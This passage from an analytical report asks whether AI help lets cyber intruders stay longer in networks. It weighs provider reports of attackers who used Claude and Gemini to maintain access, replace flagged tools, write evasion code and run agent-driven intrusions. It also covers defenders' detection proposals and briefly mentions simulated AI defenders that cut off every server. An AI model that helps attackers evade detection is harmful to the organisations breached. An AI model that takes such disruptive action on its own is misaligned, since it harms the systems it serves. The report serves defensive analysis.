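The case most relevant to longer stays is GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic described in September 2026. The group attacked military intelligence targets in Ukrainian and European governments, along with diplomats, defence organisations and makers of drone components. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including some that the group was only studying or planning to attack. Confirmed thefts include mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

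Once inside, the group, which had apparent links to a state, used AI to help keep its access to compromised accounts and to replace tools that security products had flagged. It thus relied on a model for much of the work of maintaining its intrusions. This is strong evidence that AI can take over such work from attackers, and it makes longer stays plausible.

The case does not measure whether AI help lengthened attackers' stays. One summary says that the operation ran for 130 days, but Anthropic's text does not give that figure. Even if it is correct, it describes how long the group's AI-assisted operation ran, not how long any victim stayed compromised. A 130-day operation against 20 organisations could consist of 20 consecutive stays of less than a week, or it could include a single victim that was compromised for all 130 days without noticing.

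Data from ReversingLabs, a security company that identified and classified the same malware weeks before Anthropic published, provide a partial check on the replacement of tools. The company received five versions of one component in 25 days. A defender who relied on exact file fingerprints would have seen each version as new, but a looser comparison grouped them into two variants of the code, so most of the changes were fairly shallow. The company says its data cannot show whether AI produced the versions.

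One version every five days is also a pace that a competent programmer could keep up by hand. The figures therefore confirm that the group kept changing its tools and leave open whether it needed a model to do so. They also show that changing a file did not make it unrecognisable to everyone, since ReversingLabs classified the malware anyway. (The company sells the kind of analysis that it credits with this success.)

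*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the activity matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. SVR hackers spent months inside American government networks during the SolarWinds campaign in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A stay of several months in 2026 would therefore not be new for such a group, and Anthropic does not say how long this one stayed in similar networks before it adopted Claude.

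### How strong the links to states are

Anthropic cautiously calls its attribution of GTG-20006 "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had separately linked part of the activity, an attack on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, to a cluster within the same group. That finding gives the attribution some outside support, but it does not show how much a model contributed to the attackers' success.

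Anthropic expressed more confidence about GTG-1002 but published less supporting evidence. Its report does not give the evidence for state sponsorship or include any technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. Martin notes with approval that the company did publish such traces in its September 2026 report.

The connection to a state is weakest for GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. It calls their activity a sustained espionage operation and found that they were collecting public material in line with state intelligence priorities, but it does not claim that a government directed or paid them. They also concentrated their hands-on intrusions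 on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, trainees or ambitious students hoping to sell their work.

| Group | Link to a state | Organisations targeted | Confirmed results | Length of any victim's stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored, with "high confidence" | About 30 | "A handful" of intrusions | Not given |
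| GTG-20006 | Consistent with reporting on Russia's Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight organisations, and other thefts | Not given |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage, but no stated government direction | About 50 | Systems or data at three organisations | Not given |

GTG-10007's agents saved target lists and other records between sessions, which Anthropic calls "persistent campaign memory". These records are the attackers' own notes, which can survive long after a victim has thrown the attackers out, so they don't show that the group stayed longer in any network. The group also used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. Such flaws could help someone evade detection, but Anthropic reports only that the group confirmed them in its own laboratory.

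Uncertainty about who these people are affects how to read the evidence. Anthropic warns that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because AI has given individuals abilities that once required a well-funded team. Analysts can therefore infer state involvement from patient, well-organised activity less safely than before. A student practising on nearby companies also has much less reason than an intelligence service to stay in a network for a year.

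### What attackers ask for once they are inside

The three cases are unusual compared with a broader sample. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts belonged to a mix of criminals, state actors and others. Of these accounts, 84.4% had used Claude for evasion, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement made up about a hundred of the nearly 14,000 recorded actions, or 0.7%.

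The researchers conclude that attackers used Claude mostly to prepare, and much less often to make decisions inside a live network. This limits what the high figure for evasion can show, since most of it reflects requests for tools that would be harder to detect. The researchers worked from summaries of what each account had done with Claude, so they counted these requests whether or not the resulting tools ever evaded detection.

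In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude somewhat more to explore accounts inside a network and to automate the removal of data, and somewhat less to build tools. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. Their scoring also gives extra weight to activity inside a network, so part of the rise simply reflects the increase in such activity.

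Google's reports describe a similar mixture. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* lists coding, research on targets and work after a break-in among the ways state groups had used AI. By September 2026, Google had named a group with links to China, Basin Castle, that consulted models at several stages of its attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the group used them to help disguise its malware and fix commands that had gone wrong after a break-in. Such help may save an operator time and could prevent a mistake that would alert defenders, but the article does not report that it let the group stay longer.

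The same SecurityWeek article on attackers' use of AI mentions a Chinese espionage campaign against North American research institutions that lasted several years. The article does not connect the campaign's length to the use of an AI model, and a campaign of several years may consist of many shorter intrusions.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers Google's most recent findings. The company's analysts found an operation, apparently aimed at French websites, in which no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. They did not attribute it to a government or a named group. They also found that automated tools of this kind traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, which agrees with the simulations and with the NCSC's observations. One of the attackers' scripts removed rival hackers' backdoors. If automated intruders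 routinely evict one another, AI will shorten some of their stays, though one script is thin evidence for a general trend.

Otto adds that Google had seen a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Google had reported earlier experiments by a Chinese group with an automated system that would handle both the break-in and the work afterwards. State actors clearly want agents that can operate inside a network, but neither account gives evidence that these systems had yet let attackers stay inside one for long.

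OpenAI and Microsoft add less on this point. Martin observes that OpenAI's misuse reports lack the in-depth analysis of individual campaigns that Anthropic provides, so outsiders have less evidence for judging what happened inside a victim's network. Microsoft lists persistence among the attack stages where AI appears, but that doesn't show how long any attacker stayed.

### Malware that consults a model while running

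Some malicious programs send requests to a language model from the victim's device. In principle this could help an intruder stay in the network, because a program that keeps using the model to rewrite itself has no fixed version for defenders to recognise. Google has followed these programs more closely than most companies, partly because several of them use its Gemini models.

Google has not been consistent about how advanced attackers' use of AI is. Its full report of November 2025 placed AI-enabled malware "in active operations", while a short summary that Google (2025) published the same day said that attackers were "experimenting" with such operations. Both can be true, because an attacker can experiment on a real victim, but the full report's wording suggests a more mature threat. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described its findings as "early indicators"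 and proofs of concept. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) identified more programs but still called attackers' use of AI for concealment "often experimental".

The May report lists four families of malware that AI helps conceal, but only two of them, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, query a model while running. The other two, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain harmless filler code that a model apparently wrote in advance to disguise the programs' purpose. Google links CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM to Russian activity against Ukrainian organisations, but does not name a state behind PROMPTFLUX or HONESTCUE.

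A fifth program, PROMPTSPY, comes closer to persistence. This Android backdoor, discovered by the security company ESET, uses Gemini to help it stay active on a phone. Google calls this persistence, but staying on one phone is a different problem from keeping access to an organisation's network, which has many machines and staff who may be looking for intruders. Google does not say how many phones the program infected or how long it lasted on any of them. It found no copies in its app store and disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program.

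That response exposes a weakness in the approach. A program that depends on a company's model has to keep contacting that company, which can notice the requests and refuse them. The contact also creates network traffic that a defender might see. These programs can still do harm, and some attackers run models on their own machines. Attackers have experimented with malware that queries a model during real operations, but the published evidence doesn't show that it affects how long they stay.

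### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers generally see the prompts but not the victim when a chatbot only gives advice. If the model operates the tools itself, the results come back to the model, so the provider may see a good deal of the victim's network, as the attacker does. This is how Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's movements inside a victim's systems. The provider still doesn't see the defenders' side, including whether an alarm went off, who looked at it and when they removed the intruder.

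A provider could still calculate a minimum length of stay. Suppose Claude runs a command inside a victim's network on 3 March and another on 12 April, and Anthropic closes the account the next day. The intruder had access for at least 40 days, but may have arrived earlier by other means or remained after losing Claude. If providers published this minimum for every confirmed victim, readers could compare the figures with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. If many were far above that median, there would be more reason to take seriously the idea that AI helps attackers stay longer.

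Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's own work shows the effect. In most of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report, a model directly carried out or coordinated the attack, but few of the attackers among the 832 banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Part of this difference may reflect a real change, since the September report covers later months, but cases chosen for being striking would look advanced in any year.

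Guru and colleagues included an account in their sample of 832 only if they had enough detail about its malicious activity to classify it. An attacker who gave Claude large parts of an operation would leave more detail than one who asked a few careful questions. Martin points out that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how rare the published cases are.

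The attackers a provider catches may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because its activity went on for so long and in such volume. A more patient group that used the model sparingly might have escaped notice, and the spies who stay longest are likely to be patient. Providers may therefore be missing the attackers who matter most for this question, just as dwell-time figures omit intruders nobody has found.

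Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, but it observed only the outcome with AI. Its statement that the work would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement about the outcome without AI, and probably a good one about the labour required. It offers no equivalent judgement about how many days of access the attackers would have had. The risk scores of Guru and colleagues don't provide that estimate either, because they are based on the attacker, the help the model could give and the possible impact. Claude supplied part of the rating by grading each attacker's technical skill.

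Anthropic's report is weak evidence about whether Claude helped GTG-20006 stay longer inside networks, because Anthropic does not measure the length of the group's stays. If Claude had halved the group's workload without lengthening its stays, the group would still have had good reason to use it for maintaining accounts and replacing tools, and Anthropic would have seen the same activity and written much the same report. The report might also have looked much the same if Claude had doubled the length of the stays.

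Anthropic says attackers can outpace traditional detection "at least in theory". The qualifier is apt because the company saw only the attackers' activity, and comparing their speed with the defenders' requires timings from both.

Providers can reasonably reply to much of this that they see attackers' work as it happens, whereas an investigator who arrives afterwards usually sees only the results. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, as saying that the public knows of GTG-20006 and the other September cases only because Anthropic "dug into this and disrupted it". Agranovich also warned that companies will stop publishing such reports if nobody rewards or requires them.

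The reply is convincing about the use of AI. Without providers, investigators might only have guessed that GTG-20006 delegated upkeep to AI. But investigators can sometimes detect AI use themselves. In *APT Activity Roundup 2026*, the security company Trend Micro describes finding an AI coding tool on a server from which one group controlled its attacks. It also describes how Earth Naga, a China-aligned group known for avoiding detection, used AI to develop a malicious script. Google's analysts similarly learned about the fully automated operation from files on the attackers' server.

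Google's commercial interest is a smaller worry here than the missing measurements. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) advertises a Gemini-based defence product alongside Google's November findings, which gives the company a reason to stress the danger of autonomous attacks. But its analysts also reported that the attacks were noisy, which does little to make them sound unstoppable.

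Providers' records would be far more useful if they were combined with those of the victims' investigators. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and partners, so someone may already be able to match the two. The provider could show when the model helped renew access or replace a tool, and the investigators could establish when the intruder got in, when an alert first appeared and when the intruder lost access. Even one intrusion documented this way would show whether replacing a tool had prolonged a stay that was about to end. Estimating the average effect would still require comparable intrusions by groups working without a model, which are becoming harder to find as more groups adopt AI.

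## Whether AI makes intrusions shorter instead of longer

AI could shorten intrusions by speeding them up, since an attacker who finishes quickly has little reason to stay. In several attacks in 2026, AI agents did in hours or days what investigators thought would take people weeks. Broader statistics also show faster attacks, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Some of the fastest attackers also took steps to keep their access, so attackers who work faster don't necessarily leave sooner.

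### Two weeks of work in ten hours

In September 2026, Unit 42 described an intrusion in which a person set the objectives and AI agents did most of the work. In less than ten hours, the agents mapped a company's internal systems, collected passwords and other secrets, and took over its most powerful accounts. Unit 42 estimated that people would have needed about two weeks. The attacker used known methods and did not exploit any previously unknown software flaws.

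The two weeks are an estimate, since nobody ran the same attack without agents, and Unit 42 states it loosely. It compares the effort to that of several "red teams", groups that attack a company with its permission, but doesn't give their size. The agents were at least 34 times as fast as people if the two weeks run around the clock, or at least eight times as fast if they mean ten eight-hour working days. Professional break-in investigators could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of eight.

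Unit 42 learned about the AI partly from the attacker, who said during negotiations that he had used leading models and software designed to run them in attacks. His claim deserves some suspicion, because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable. But Unit 42 also saw several agents calling models at the same time and passing structured notes to each other, as well as scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. These observations are much better evidence of AI use than investigators usually have.

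Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* that Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack and corrected this a day later. The attacker demanded money, but Unit 42 doesn't report that he encrypted anything. Encryption makes an intrusion obvious, whereas an attacker who only copies data can leave the victim's systems running and may keep his access to them.

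This attacker did try to keep his access. He set up several overlapping ways back into the network and tried to plant more backdoors, but the company's controls on unapproved changes blocked those. He also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses and left it for the victim, so he wasn't trying to remain unnoticed. He may have wanted the extra access in case he was thrown out before he finished, or as leverage in the negotiations, but Unit 42 doesn't give a reason.

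The ten hours measure how long the attack took to carry out. Unit 42 doesn't report when the company discovered the intruder or how long his ways back into the network kept working, so the case is strong evidence that AI saved him work but only weak evidence that his stay was short.

### Time at work and time inside

A later set of cases shows the difference between working time and length of stay more clearly. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions over to agents, which used standard tools and left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026. In one, the agent was active for 140 minutes spread over two days. Another lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000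 commands.

Agents can therefore work very fast during an intrusion that lasts for days, and here the speed of individual steps was a poor guide to how long the intrusion lasted. Twelve days is close to Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, although a campaign may include more than one victim. The attacker might have been waiting for something, or the agent might have needed that long.

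Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports a similar saving of labour. The security company Sygnia found that a lone attacker used agents to complete an attack in 72 hours that would otherwise have taken weeks. Here too, the longer time is what investigators would have expected people to take, not a measurement.

These cases changed the tone of Unit 42's assessments. Earlier in 2026, the team's Andy Piazza had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. By late August, the team thought AI had moved the advantage from defenders to attackers, according to *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because attackers can gain an advantage by using old methods faster. Piazza had also warned that organisations that rely mainly on detection and response might struggle if AI made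 attackers faster.

### What the broader figures measure

Individual cases can't show whether intrusions in general are getting faster. The most widely quoted figures on the overall trend come from Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), CrowdStrike (2026) and Microsoft's October 2026 report, which Coker summarises. The three companies time different things.

| Company | What it times | Which intrusions | Reported change |
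|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | First compromise to confirmed data theft | Fastest quarter | 285 minutes in 2024 to 72 in 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | First access to movement onto a second system (breakout time) | Financial crime | Average of about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Finding credentials, lateral movement and data theft | Attackers using AI | "Days to minutes" |

Palo Alto Networks' figure seems to mean that a quarter of the thefts had happened within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes the year before. But the share that took less than an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. At least 19% of thefts therefore took less than 72 minutes in 2024, compared with about 25% in 2025. A rise of at most six percentage points was enough to cut the headline figure by three-quarters, so the figure doesn't show that attacks in general became four times as fast.

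The typical theft may not have become faster in 2025. Palo Alto Networks gives a median time of two days for that year. An article from the same company, *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*, also gives two days for 2024, down from nine in 2021, but calls these figures means. If the company used the same measure throughout, most of the fall came before 2025. The article links the fall to the arrival of AI, but its only evidence is that the fall came afterward.

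Palo Alto Networks has some direct evidence that AI saves attackers time. In one ransomware case, its investigators recovered scripts that looked partly AI-written and ran across hundreds of systems. It also simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes, though the simulation doesn't show how often criminals move that fast. The company concedes that it cannot directly observe much of what attackers do with AI, because they do it on their own machines.

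Changes other than AI could have made thefts faster. Data from online software services was relevant to 23% of Palo Alto Networks' cases in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. An attacker who logs in to such a service with a stolen password may find the data he wants without first crossing the victim's internal network. Palo Alto Networks doesn't separate this effect from that of AI.

CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers only criminals who attack for money, not spies. The company reports a 65% increase in speed, which means the average time fell by about 40%. It writes that this happened "as AI accelerated attacks", but it doesn't compare attackers who used AI with those who didn't. Such a comparison should be possible, because CrowdStrike already identifies some groups as "AI-enabled" and counted 89% more attacks by them in 2025. It could start by publishing their breakout times separately.

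In a blog post on the same findings, CrowdStrike (2026) suggests another explanation for the speed. Attackers increasingly used valid passwords and trusted connections, and 82% of the company's detections involved no malware. Someone who already has a working password needs less time to reach a second system. The fastest breakout on record, 27 seconds, does not necessarily require AI either, since an ordinary script can run that quickly. Michael Clark of Sysdig told CyberScoop that attackers had been scripting attacks for years. He thought the JadePuffer extortion case was different because an AI agent ran it, though the agent did not complete every step.

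Microsoft makes the strongest causal claim with the least support. Even a drop from two days to half an hour would be nearly a hundredfold, far more than the other companies found. Microsoft's figure covers a later period, when agents were more capable, but neither Coker's article nor Microsoft's own summary gives an average, a number of cases or a comparison with attackers who worked without AI. The figure probably describes what the most capable attackers can now do. Microsoft also wrote, about poorly controlled user accounts, that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI".

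The evidence that AI speeds up attacks is therefore better in the individual cases, where investigators could see AI agents at work, than in the averages, where companies mostly name AI as the likely reason.

### Quick thieves who keep a way back

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who moved fast and were also interested in keeping access. Anthropic labels them GTG-50014 and suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another operation, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

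These criminals usually created new credentials so that they would still have access after a victim replaced the stolen ones, although Anthropic calls them "smash-and-grab opportunists", which suggests they left as soon as they had the data. Continued access is useful because a software provider's systems can lead to its customers, and criminals can sell working access to others.

Anthropic doesn't report how long the new credentials lasted. The closest figure it gives is for a key to an AI service, which the criminals stole from one victim and used for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Using a victim's AI account is different from staying in its network, but the example shows that a quick theft can give an attacker something that stays useful for weeks.

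GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. At one, the activist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would infect the victim again. Anthropic says this was "presumably to maintain persistence", and no other purpose seems to fit as well. Anthropic doesn't report whether the victim restored the backups or whether the activist regained access that way.

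Interfering with backups is not new. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers had affected backups in 26% of its extortion cases in 2025, which makes it harder for victims to recover without paying. The activist's case is more remarkable for how much one person did. Alongside the intrusions, the activist built a search platform and loaded it with tens of millions of records, so that people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. AI seems to have done work that would once have taken a team, and some of that work went into keeping access.

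Criminals who use AI sometimes stay longer than the fastest cases suggest. VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* describes a program that gave extortionists access to a server for more than a week. IBM's investigators considered the program technically mediocre. The attackers deployed it late in the intrusion, so their total stay was even longer. They might have stayed just as long with a program written by a person, but using AI to help write this one did not make them hurry.

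AI can help attackers both work faster and hide their activity. CrowdStrike reports that a criminal group it calls Punk Spider used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster and to erase evidence. Because missing evidence can lead investigators to record an intrusion as shorter than it was, AI may appear to have shortened intrusions more than it has.

### Why extortionists can leave and spies cannot

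A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much to extortionists. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each day of finding and expelling an intruder. An extortionist who needs two weeks would finish before being found 23% of the time. If AI agents cut his work to ten hours, he would finish 96% of the time. If AI instead made him half as likely to be found each day, and he still needed two weeks, he would finish 49% of the time.

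The attacker therefore gains far more from working quickly than from hiding better. Agents may be easier to notice than people, which would reduce the benefit, but in this example he would have to be about 34 times as noticeable per hour to lose it entirely. Working faster can shorten his recorded stay even if he has become harder to find, as with the extortionist in the earlier example who announces himself sooner.

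More extortionists are also skipping encryption, which leaves them less to do inside the network. In Palo Alto Networks' cases, the share of extortion attacks that involved encryption fell from 92% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. Attackers who skip it can demand payment as soon as they have the data. Some will still want a way back in, either to steal more or to reach the victim's customers, but they no longer need one to get paid.

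The same calculation gives the opposite result for a spy, who gains a little from speed and much more from concealment. If defenders have a 1% chance of finding him each day, he stays for 100 days on average. If he spends the first two weeks locating the correspondence he wants, he can expect to read it for about 87 days. AI agents that found it in ten hours would raise this to almost 100 days but would not change how long he stays. If AI instead halved his daily chance of being found, he would stay for 200 days on average and could read the correspondence for about 186 of them.

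This fits spies' behaviour in 2025, when groups linked to China were still breaking into network devices to secure what CrowdStrike calls "long-term access for intelligence collection", even as criminals moved between systems faster. Palo Alto Networks describes a year-long campaign against technology and outsourcing companies by a group that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor. Neither company reports that faster tools led such groups to leave earlier.

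Palo Alto Networks says that state actors "appear most interested in using AI to strengthen persistence", though it adds that evidence of large-scale adoption remains limited. None of its examples shows that attackers stayed longer. One is malware linked to Russian intelligence that saved labour by taking instructions from a language model instead of a human operator. The others are fake identities that North Korean groups created with AI, which helped attackers get in. GTG-20006's use of AI to maintain its access is a better example of the interest that Palo Alto Networks describes.

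## Gaps in monitoring and what defenders gain from AI

Spies gain more from staying hidden than from moving fast, and they have less to hide when their victims monitor less. In some of the longest intrusions uncovered in 2025, attackers stayed for about a year on devices that hardly anyone monitored, and investigators did not attribute the long stays to AI. Defenders are also adopting AI, which could help them find such intruders sooner, but the evidence for that is mostly forecasts and proposals.

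### A year on unmonitored devices

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a system they have already compromised. From March 2025, Mandiant investigated intrusions that used it at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) attribute the activity to groups they suspect have links to China. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

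The attackers put the backdoor on network appliances, such as the devices that connect a company to the internet, and on the systems that manage its virtual servers. These appliances usually cannot run the security software that monitors laptops and ordinary servers. Many organisations also lack a full list of them and leave them out of central logging.

Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so one that discovers an intruder on day 393 has lost its records of the first 303 days. In many of the cases, Mandiant could not determine how the group first got in, and the missing evidence may also have made some stays look shorter than they were.

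Neither account names AI as a cause. Yoder and colleagues attribute the long stays to the choice of devices, methods that produced almost no telemetry, and changes to the backdoor. Kutscher discusses AI separately and does not connect it with BRICKSTORM. The dates also make it unlikely that AI played a large role. Mandiant published its findings in September 2025, so a stay of average length must have begun by August 2024, about a year before Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

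The case is often a good illustration of poor monitoring, but it also involved considerable skill. In at least one intrusion, the group used a previously unknown software flaw. It adapted its backdoor to devices from several manufacturers and usually kept two or more compromised devices in reserve. At one victim, after the investigation had started, it installed a new copy of the backdoor that was set to stay inactive for months. The lack of monitoring made long stays possible, but few attackers in 2024 could have exploited it so well.

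### Logs that nobody kept

Sophos found that missing logs were the second most common weakness in its "everything else" category among its mostly smaller clients. Cases of logs missing because of retention limits doubled in a year. The company traces most of the rise to firewalls that by default kept logs for only seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. It mentions hardware limits as one possible reason and does not mention AI.

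Sophos does not say how many cases the doubling represents, so the problem could still be fairly small. General unavailability, which includes logs that never existed, remained the more common cause. But a 24-hour limit is short even for ordinary crime. The median intrusion in the same data lasted three days, so the firewall's record of a typical intruder's arrival would be gone by the time anyone noticed the intrusion.

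Missing logs matter more once defenders suspect an intrusion. They don't lengthen an attacker's stay by themselves, because logs reveal an intruder only if someone reads them. In 42% of Sophos's cases, investigators could establish only that the attacker had used compromised credentials, often because too little telemetry survived to show how the attacker got them. Victims who don't know how an intruder got in may leave that route open, and if they can't trace the intruder's movements, they may miss a second way back in.

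### What a model adds where nobody is watching

BRICKSTORM lends support to the sceptical view of AI. In the earlier example, AI halved the spy's daily chance of discovery on monitored computers, so he stayed for 200 days instead of 100. On an unmonitored device, his main risk might be a tip from outside. If the chance of that is 0.25% a day, he stays for 400 days. Advice from AI on avoiding security software would not help him there, because the device has none.

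The same figures also show why the sceptics could be wrong. An attacker who moves from the monitored computers to the unmonitored device gains 300 days, three times what he gained by hiding better. If models help more attackers find unmonitored devices and work on unfamiliar ones, they could lengthen stays considerably without making anyone better at hiding.

There is reasonable evidence that AI helps attackers find weak points. In a November post quoted by Martin, NCSC officials wrote that a forgotten key or unprotected connection that "might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes". Microsoft reports that attackers got in through internet-facing applications in 24% of incidents in its 2026 reporting year, up from 15%. Coker says the rise is likely linked to attackers' use of AI to find flaws, but Microsoft doesn't separate AI from other causes.

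These observations concern how attackers get in. An attacker who wants to stay on an unmonitored device also needs software that works on it and the restraint to avoid attracting attention elsewhere. None of the published cases described so far shows an attacker using a model to do all this and then remaining for months. The dozen agents that Sophos saw writing evasion code were working against products that protect monitored computers, so they are evidence of a different kind of help. Models could plausibly enable more groups to achieve stays like those seen with BRICKSTORM, but there is very little direct evidence that they have.

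Defenders can use the same ability to find forgotten devices before attackers do. They have an advantage because they are allowed to look and they know which devices they bought. Yoder and colleagues' advice on finding BRICKSTORM starts with a complete inventory, because defenders can't monitor devices they have forgotten.

### The NCSC's assessment of autumn 2026

The NCSC's evidence is more recent than Mandiant's or Sophos's, and it covers attacks in which AI agents carried out much of the attack work. Since September 2026, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks across several sectors. Johnson reports that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The weaknesses exploited were all familiar, and NCSC officials thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen.

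Earlier that month, the agency had sounded less alarmed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was helping to uncover. The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase markedly from a low base while the total number of exploited flaws grows much more slowly than the number discovered. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a count, so the size of the rise is unclear.

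The judgement about good practice is strong evidence that most victims did not need new kinds of defence. It is limited as evidence about persistence because it mostly concerns keeping attackers out and can cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

A week later, the NCSC called the defeat of AISI's hardest range "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice was still conventional. Good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks, but the range's defeat gives some reason to doubt that it will stop nearly all future ones.

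Faster patching also does little about an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher estimates that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before a patch was available. An organisation that installs every patch on the day of release can therefore still have an intruder, and patching the flaw will not remove a backdoor the intruder has already installed.

### Sorting alerts and finding weaknesses

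In an early assessment of AI, the NCSC expected better detection and more secure design to offset the threat, but did not say by how much. Sorting alerts is one of the more promising uses of AI against long intrusions. Security systems produce far more warnings than people can read, and an AI system can group related ones, discard obvious false alarms and pass the rest to staff in order of importance.

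Suppose a company gets 2,000 alerts a day and its staff can read 200. A spy in its network causes one alert every 20 days. If staff choose alerts at random and recognise any the spy caused, they will read one in ten of his alerts and find him after about 200 days on average. If AI puts half of his alerts among the 200 that staff read, they will find him after about 40 days. This sorting would not shorten the stay of a spy on a device that sends no alerts.

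*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, May 2026) contains the most developed proposals of this kind. The researchers, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call for "detection-in-depth", meaning several layers of detection both inside networks and across organisations. They expect attackers' AI agents to vary their behaviour, making signs of an attack harder to identify and quicker to go out of date. They also expect these agents to blend in with the legitimate AI agents that companies increasingly run.

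They propose five measures:

- Verifiable identities would let operators of critical infrastructure recognise legitimate agents.
- Decoy systems would attract hostile agents and record what they do.
- AI would sort and interpret alerts.
- A common standard would make providers' warnings about agents quicker to use.
- An international exchange would combine records from AI providers, cloud companies and others.

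Some laboratory evidence supports decoys, since the agents in Liu and colleagues' test repeatedly set them off. Decoys could also warn defenders in parts of a network where ordinary security software cannot run. They would work less well against a spy who has found what he wants and stopped exploring. The exchange is more interesting for measuring persistence, since it could help match providers' records with those of victims' investigators.

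Mittelsteadt and colleagues justify the emphasis on detection by citing research in which modest improvements sharply reduced attackers' chances of success. The reasoning is sound for long stays, because a small daily risk accumulates. With a 0.25% chance of discovery each day, about 40% of intruders would last a year. Doubling the chance to 0.5% would cut that to about 16%. This calculation shows the value of better detection, but not that any of the five measures would achieve it. The paper also forecasts that agents will be hard to detect, but six months later the NCSC was still seeing noisy activity from agents. It allowed that this could change.

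Microsoft thinks attackers have been the first to benefit from AI. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Coker reports it alongside Microsoft's advice to invest in AI-based defences, which Microsoft sells. But the NCSC, which has no product to sell, reached a similar view. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, gives two reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's AI can easily detect whether an attack worked, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may also have no consequences for the attacker, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the systems it was meant to protect.

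The simulated defenders that made every server on a network unreachable are an example of the second problem. Real defenders face it even without AI in charge. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem partly due to widespread patching of flaws that AI found.

Chismon's argument applies much more strongly to automated responses than to detection. An AI system that reads logs and reports odd activity changes nothing on the network, and a person can decide how to respond. Waiting for that decision hardly matters against a spy who has been inside for a year, though it may be disastrous against a thief who needs only an hour. AI that only detects could therefore be most useful against the longest stays, provided the necessary records exist. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and says that organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous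 defence.

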